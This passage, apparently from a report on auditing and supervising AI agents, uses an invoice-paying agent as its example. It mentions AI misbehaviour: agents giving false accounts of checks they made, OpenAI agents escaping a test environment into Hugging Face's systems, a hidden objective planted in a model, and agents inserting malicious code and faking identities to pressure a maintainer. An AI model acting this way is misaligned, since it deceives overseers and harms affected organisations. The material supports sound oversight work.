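An auditor can check part of the agent's explanation against its tool calls. If the accounting system has no record of the agent opening delivery record 8812, the claimed match is false. If the agent did open it, the auditor still doesn't know whether the record affected its decision. To test that, the auditor can run a copy of the agent on the same invoice without the delivery record. If the copy still pays, the match was probably not the reason for the payment. The test needs several runs, because agents can act differently on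 identical instructions.

An agent's written reasoning is more useful to an auditor when it reveals a fault. If the agent writes that it will skip the delivery check, the auditor has a lead worth following, but a written account of every check is weak evidence that the agent made them. The company should keep the reasoning but never use it as a substitute for the record of tool calls.

### How much access an auditor needs

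An auditor with black-box access, the most limited kind, can only send queries to the system and look at the answers. For the invoice agent, this would mean submitting test invoices and seeing which ones it pays. With internal access, the auditor can also see some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words or the activity in its layers. A third kind, access to documents and staff, covers the vendor's release notes, test results and internal messages, as well as the engineer who can explain why a safeguard disappeared.

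In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that querying a model doesn't show auditors enough. Access to its internals lets them attack the model more effectively and look for the causes of its behaviour, while documents and other information about its development help them choose what to test. A later exercise gave the argument some support. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that its makers had hidden in it, while a team limited to queries did not.

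Companies restrict access even after serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They had some access to people and documents but could not query the main model involved, which is the most basic kind of model access. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

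In a paper published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much difference access makes and whether auditors with less access can make up for it with more data or computing power. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about another model. They varied the probe's size, how much of the model's interior it could see, and how many queries or transcripts it received. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

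In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this task. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

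The manipulation task gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect the switch in 1,500 small models. Its score measured how well it separated switched answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it received. Full access to the layers raised the score to roughly 0.7 on average.

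For lie detection, the probe classified replies from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More examples partly compensated for a lack of internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with one layer and 100 transcripts. But the probes had mostly learned to detect the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others, and for some kinds more data or access lowered the score.

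Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their evidence is enough to reject a single access rule for every audit, but it doesn't show how much of each an audit needs. Two of the tasks used tiny artificial models, and none involved an agent with tools. The experiments also didn't vary access to logs, documents or staff, which would probably matter most to the invoice company.

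Still, the results help the company decide what to ask for. The number of wrong payments, like the fairness gap, is measured from outputs, so a large set of checked payments is more useful than access to the model's layers. Checking whether the vendor tested the version the company runs is closer to the manipulation task. The company can't confirm this by reading the test results, but it can run its own tests or inspect the vendor's release records. To catch lies, it can compare the agent's claims with delivery records, which is cheaper than training a lie detector and much easier to explain to a supplier.

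### How many payments to check

Suppose 1% of payments are wrong and an auditor picks *n* at random. Each has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is 0.99^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99^*n*. With 100 payments, this is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 payments.

Rarer errors need far larger samples:

| Share of payments that are wrong | Random sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time at ten minutes each |
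|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

The company's two reviewers could check 299 payments in about three days. If they find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but at 2,000 payments a day that could still mean nearly 20 wrong payments daily. This assumes the reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they miss one in five, they need to check 373 payments for the same confidence. The result also applies only to the period they sampled, so an update the next morning can make it out of date.

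Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. In the $300,000 fraud, 40 of about 20,000 payments over two weeks went to the fraudster, or 0.2%. A random sample of 299 would have had about a 45% chance of including at least one. A list of every payment to a recently changed account would have included all 40, and one phone call to the supplier would have revealed the fraud. The company should check every case in a few dangerous categories like this one, because a single miss can cost more than a year of checking.

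Targeted checks find only the problems that someone thought to look for. If an agent started paying the wrong rate of tax, the error would not show up on a list of changed accounts, but a random sample would catch it if it happened often enough. The company therefore needs both. It should draw the random sample from the bank's list of payments, because a sample from the agent's log cannot include a payment that the agent failed to record.

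### What the records cost

The main difficulty with these records is reading them, and storage is the smaller expense. If the company makes 2,000 payments a day and each produces one megabyte of scanned invoices, instructions and replies, it collects 2 gigabytes a day, or about 500 gigabytes over 250 working days. It can save effort by storing each document once, logging its hash, and giving auditors a short, searchable entry for each payment that links to the details.

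Privacy is harder to deal with. The log will hold the bank details of self-employed suppliers, and perhaps an invoice that mentions somebody's medical treatment. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call this a traceability paradox, because the records that let people trace an error can also become a form of surveillance. Their article came out of a three-day workshop with 30 experts and mostly sets out directions for research. It suggests layered records, access based on a person's role, and shorter retention for routine data than for evidence. It also proposes a good test of whether the arrangement works: each party should be able to answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

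Existing tools can already do some of this. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event, so the company can disclose one payment without opening the rest. When the retention period ends, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents but keeps the decision and the hashes. An auditor can still verify the hash chain but can no longer read what the agent read. If a supplier might dispute a payment after a year, the company should not erase its contents after six months.

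The log also records what staff do. If it shows that a reviewer approved 30 payments in four minutes, an auditor has good reason to look into it, because nobody can check a payment properly in eight seconds. But a manager could use the same entries to rank reviewers by speed, which would reward the fastest approvals. If managers instead required ten minutes per case, reviewers could leave a case open on screen without checking it. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

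A reasonable compromise is for the company to tell reviewers exactly what it records and to keep those entries out of routine performance reviews. Auditors could work with code numbers instead of names, and ask for a name only when they need to question someone about a particular payment.

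## Who carries out the audit

The invoice company's two payment reviewers could draw the random sample, phone the suppliers and compare the bank statement with the log, but they work under the head of accounts payable, who owns the agent. A supplier or a bank would therefore have little reason to trust their report. An auditor needs enough access to find a fault and enough independence to report it, which is a hard combination to get because the people with the best access are usually employees.

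The company could use its own internal auditors or hire an outside firm. In some industries it would also answer to an evaluator that a government has chosen or given powers to. For an agent like this one, they compare as follows:

| Auditor | What it can see | Whom it tells | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In principle, everything inside the company, but at the vendor only what the contract allows | The board or its audit committee | Its staff depend on the company for their careers, and may have helped design the controls |
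| Outside firm hired by the company | Whatever the company agrees to show it | The company, and others if the contract allows | It wants to be hired again, and may sell the company other services |
| Evaluator chosen or empowered by government | Whatever the law lets it demand | The authority, and sometimes the public | Political pressure, and reliance on the industry for expertise |

The third column matters because an audit does not oblige anyone to act. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information that others have to understand and use. Even a perfect report will not change what the agent does if its recipient cannot restrict the agent.

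### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. Banks, listed companies and public bodies have employed them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how the job might look at the companies that train the most capable AI models. One reason for the paper was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires each company that signs it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately.

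Under the proposal, a chief audit executive draws up an audit plan and the board approves it. The auditors are separate from the product and safety teams, and none of their pay should depend on a model's release. An engineer who moves into audit from a safety team would need to wait before auditing controls they recently helped design.

The auditors would work at three levels. At the model level, they check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect what the model does and whether its safeguards hold under attack. At the system level, they examine access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they ask who can approve a release, what information reaches them and whether staff can escalate a problem. Model-level findings are the most expensive to produce, and they go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new attacks. Governance findings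 are cheap and last longer, but they can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when hackers exploited a known vulnerability it had failed to patch.

They also sort the information auditors need into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as system documentation and written controls
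- operational, such as interviews, walkthroughs and incident records
- technical, such as logs, code, test results and model weights

Operational information is the easiest to leave out of an audit. Without it, auditors can confirm that a procedure exists but not that anybody follows it. Auditors should offer only limited assurance if the company withholds something they need, and should explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

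Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists. The company's own staff can keep the most sensitive material, while the outsiders supply expertise and some credibility. The arrangement can also change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

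This whole design draws on auditing standards and other industries, and nobody has yet shown how well it works at an AI developer. Its best feature is the reporting line, which protects auditors from a manager who dislikes their findings, but not from a board that wants the product released as much as the manager does.

### Outside auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders use confidential information to verify what AI developers say about safety and security. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from demand for these audits. This is a reason to examine the proposal's safeguards closely, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

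Their most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which shows how far an audit relied on the company's word:

| Level | What the auditors can offer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company and speaking mainly about one system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
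| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A statement that "independent experts reviewed the system" could mean that they read the vendor's test results or that they reran the tests themselves.

The usual problem with outside auditors is that the audited company picks and pays them, so a firm that reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, and they want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. These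 rules are sensible, but disclosure alone would not remove the incentive to be lenient.

Besides money, the need to keep developers willing to invite outsiders can put pressure on auditors. METR carried out its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI first planned only two days of on-site work, then extended it over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said they had drafted and redacted the report partly with an eye to the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

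This unusually candid admission describes a bias that no rule on fees would remove. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law. The researchers were therefore there at OpenAI's invitation, and an evaluator in that position has to consider whether it will be invited back.

### Evaluators with public authority

A public evaluator can demand access instead of negotiating for it. EU financial regulators can do this with technology providers that support a bank's critical functions, because DORA requires the bank's contracts with those providers to allow it. A regulator can also compare companies and audit them repeatedly, whereas an outside firm's involvement usually ends with its contract.

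Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with AI developers. A government that wants its AI industry to beat competitors may also not want bad news about it. Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms do the audits, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

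This is probably the best available arrangement for large AI developers, because an auditor would have something to lose by being lenient. It still depends on the supervising body having the staff and the will to check.

### What an ordinary deployer can use

The invoice company trains no models and has no frontier risks to audit, but it can copy the reporting line almost unchanged. Whoever audits the agent should report to the board or its audit committee, not to the finance director, who accepted the risk. A company too small for an audit department could ask a board member with no role in finance to commission an outside accountant. The accountant should take instructions from that board member and send them the report.

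Most model-level audit work doesn't apply to the company, which cannot inspect the model and would gain little if it could. Work at the other two levels does apply. An auditor can check whether the agent can still change bank details and release payments, who has raised its limits since the last audit, and whether the reviewers actually phone suppliers. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to system-level work, so the company doesn't need an AI laboratory to do it.

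The company should also adopt Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. The auditor of the invoice agent might write that this version put all 20 test payments to changed accounts on hold. That finding would lapse with the vendor's next update, whereas a finding about who may raise the daily limit could remain valid all year. So the company can rely on nightly tests to check the agent's behaviour and audit the decisions people make around it once a year.

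Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is fast for an audit department, but the agent would make 60,000 to 80,000 payments in that time. In an emergency, the company would have to restrict the agent before the auditors begin their work.

Levels 3 and 4 of the assurance scale are irrelevant to a company like this, but the auditor's report should still list what the auditor checked personally and what they accepted on the vendor's word. If the safeguard on bank details is in the second list, the board can ask for it to be checked independently.

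### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers hiring software that scores or sorts candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

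The employer can choose and pay the auditor, as long as the auditor had no part in developing or using the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The main calculation is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

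In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates, under 5% in each case.

Some of the other 95% of employers may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that a recruiter's final say took theirs outside the definition. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. An employer with a bad result also has a motive to read the definition narrowly, because publishing the result could help someone sue.

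The New York State Comptroller (2025) later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

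It is not surprising that there are few complaints, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked them, let alone that an audit should exist. The comptroller's figures are better evidence of weak enforcement than the 18 reports, because two sets of officials examined the same companies and reached very different totals. Neither source measured whether audited tools became fairer, so there is little evidence that the audits changed hiring.

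An audit requirement is much weaker if the audited party decides whether it applies and no one checks that decision. The invoice company could make the same mistake internally by requiring audits of "high-impact agents" and letting each owner decide whether their agent is one. It can avoid this by requiring owners to file a short reason for every exemption and having internal audit check a few.

### The White House Accord

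The largest American AI companies have also promised audits, though no law requires them. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models through internal controls, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

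This closely resembles the arrangement in banks, and in principle it is a good one. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what an auditor must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains.

The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, by which time the official list had SpaceX in place of xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the terms:

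| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

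A company can meet the first date by signing a contract, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything. The auditors will also be in place up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except the company's own policies. Enforcement of New York's law was poor even though the law included fines, required a public summary and was overseen by a city department. But six famous companies are much easier to monitor than every employer in New York, and missing a deadline would embarrass them. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

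None of this binds the companies that build products on these models, or those that use them. The invoice company might benefit if its vendor's model comes from a signatory, but only when the fault is in the model itself.

### Who decides what gets published

An auditor who reports only to the board can help the company correct itself, but outsiders learn the findings only if the auditor can publish them. In autumn 2026, evaluators and AI companies were arguing about whether auditors should be able to publish.

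In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had been made.

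Earlier evaluations were sometimes subject to stricter publication terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers:

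| Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks |
| More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Employee-like | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and assigns their access tier, so a new evaluator who hopes for better access has a reason to please the company.

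OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, helping them debug models during training. That may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than auditing, and Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge later whether the debugging succeeded.

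Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites for Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

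Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is an important right. The work will involve six people for four months. Redactions that protect real secrets are tolerable if readers know that something is missing and the evaluator can say whether it affects the conclusion. A right to approve reports before publication is much worse, because readers of a favourable report can't tell whether an unfavourable one went unpublished.

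### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR needed OpenAI's employees to talk to it because documents and system access alone could not fully explain the Hugging Face incident. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that.

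The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, orally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was told the reason was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and took this to imply a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denies. Wang was told the reason was repeated access to an executive's email, and says the company left that access in place for nearly a year after Wang asked for it to be removed. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

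The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI began looking for the source after a news site wrote in September about the design of the company's latest model. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the inquiry, according to Balesni. They asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and all three researchers say they never shared any outside the company.

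Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have described the conversations they remember, but say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They may also have broken a rule unintentionally, and managers who found them troublesome may have been quick to enforce it.

Uncertainty about what employees may tell evaluators makes an auditor's work harder. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who passes its secrets to a competitor or a reporter, but employees who can't tell which conversation with an evaluator might get them fired are safest saying very little. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. That is one side's account, and nobody has measured it, but it is what one would expect. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety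 Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The protocols that OpenAI announced in November include a part on employee discussions.

A company that invites an auditor in can put in writing beforehand which subjects staff may discuss, which channel they should use and what they must hold back. Staff should be able to talk to the auditor privately, as METR proposed in October, and the auditor should choose whom to interview. If the company later suspects a leak, someone outside the audited department should investigate, and the company should give anyone it disciplines the reasons in writing.

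At the invoice company, a payments reviewer might know that the head of accounts payable asks for faster approvals at the end of each month. The log would show only that approvals speed up. If the head chooses whom the auditor may interview, that reviewer probably won't be included.

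## Training and supporting the people who supervise agents

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and ignorance is only one. A payments reviewer who approves faster at the end of the month, for example, may already know what a forged letter looks like. A company that sends all its reviewers on a course without first finding out why they miss errors will probably fix the wrong problem.

### Why reviewers miss errors

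Some of the largest measured effects of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped considerably, but even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

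In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the check in two. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five.

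Skill in the subject seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This gives the invoice company a reason to recruit reviewers who know accounts payable, even if they have never used an agent.

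Automation bias varies with the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, whereas many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. If a company's software requires a two-page form to reject an invoice but only one click to approve it, the software encourages automation bias.

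### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the gradual loss of attention as someone answers one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of it among people supervising an agent. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

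Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and those who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Real reviewers might do better than 13.6%, but they probably tire too.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They probably pay more attention to a plan because it is one readable decision about something they care about, while a permission request is often a line of code that follows dozens of others that afternoon. Plans may also be wrong more often, so attention probably explains only part of the gap.

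Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which may well be a better use of their time. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. This way of working also suits a programmer watching one agent better than a clerk whose agent makes a payment every 14 seconds.

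*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that extra review can make a process less safe because reviewers get tired. Suppose the company's two reviewers check 100 payments a day, spending ten minutes on each. Five of the 100 are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, so they stop three. Their manager then sends them 400 payments a day, eight of which are wrong. In the same working hours, they have two and a half minutes for each. If their catch rate falls to 30%, they stop 2.4 wrong payments a day on average, so more wrong payments go out than when they checked only 100.

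*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster could send the invoice company 200 trivial changes of address, followed by a fraudulent change of bank details.

### Requests that come too late or leave out the facts

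Even an alert expert can't check information they aren't shown. If the approval request shows a familiar supplier and a normal amount, but not that the account number changed yesterday, a careful reviewer will approve the fraud. If the request arrives after the transfer has left the bank, the reviewer can object to the payment but not stop it.

IMDA recommends giving reviewers short requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent translates complicated commands into plain language and points out side effects. These explanations help, but they can be wrong, and the reviewers who depend on them most are the least able to notice. The invoice company's approval screen should therefore show the old account, the new one, who changed it and when, all taken directly from the accounting system. The agent's own summary can go underneath.

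Some requests also need an answer other than yes or no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details or adds missing context before the action goes ahead. A payments reviewer might correct an amount or hold back half of an invoice while the supplier finds the delivery note. If no reviewer is available, IMDA advises that the system refuse the action by default. Otherwise a payment could go out unreviewed because both reviewers were away.

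### Does required oversight make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies calling for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that these policies rest on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly contradicts. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and so lets agencies adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to abandon. When such a system fails, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to be watching it.

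Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either. The public could then review the agency's case.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the diagnosis and add that supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to supervise it. But they want to repair human oversight, because nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so somebody has to watch while it works. They propose many supports for reviewers, including breaks, rotation, better-timed requests and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from what they approve. The list is sensible, but most of it comes from research on other kinds of automation, and they offer little evidence of how well it works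 with agents.

Others would reply to Green by automating the review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human to the check would have blocked only those six more, which is a poor return on a reviewer's salary. But the check looks for destructive or unauthorised commands, and a payment to a forged account looks like any other payment. Someone has to phone the supplier to discover the forgery. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

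Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, and a private company doesn't need public approval for its accounting software. But the demand for evidence applies well to companies too. The finance director who accepts the risk of the invoice agent should not count the two reviewers as a safeguard until someone has measured what they catch.

### What each person needs to learn

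ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, recommends training on agents that fits each role and uses situations staff may actually face. For the invoice agent, that could mean the following:

| Role | About the agent | About the work | When to escalate | What to practise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | What it may pay, and how a stuck or repeating run looks | A normal day's number and total of payments | An odd total, or an instruction nobody recognises | Pausing the agent, then ringing the supervisor |
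| Payments reviewers | Invented matches, hidden instructions, paying twice | Matching an invoice by hand and verifying a bank account | The same fault at two suppliers | Refusing an urgent and plausible payment |
| Payments supervisor | Which control halts which part of the process | Which suppliers can't wait | Reviewers falling behind, or missing planted errors | Pausing at the busiest hour of the month |
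| Agent owner | Every permission, and what the last update changed | Payment rules and supplier contracts | More errors than the finance director accepted | Cutting the agent's volume while invoices pile up |
| Finance director | The share of payments nobody reviews | What a wrong payment costs | A loss that the board should hear about | Keeping the agent off when managers want it back |

The second column needs updating whenever the vendor changes the product. Reviewers learn more from the faults of their own agent than from general lessons about AI "hallucinations", though those are a start. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches its customers that its agents can misread unusual career paths and are less reliable on candidates with little data. An agent that handles invoices might have similar trouble with credit notes, or with suppliers that have just merged.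 IMDA also wants training to cover the limits of an agent's written reasoning.

Reviewers need to practise refusing because the pressure to approve can be considerable. ICAEW describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A payments reviewer is more likely to get a call from an angry sales manager, but the training exercise is much the same. Someone plausible and impatient asks the reviewer to release a payment when the paperwork is almost complete. The reviewer has to say no, and should then see that nothing bad happens to them for refusing.

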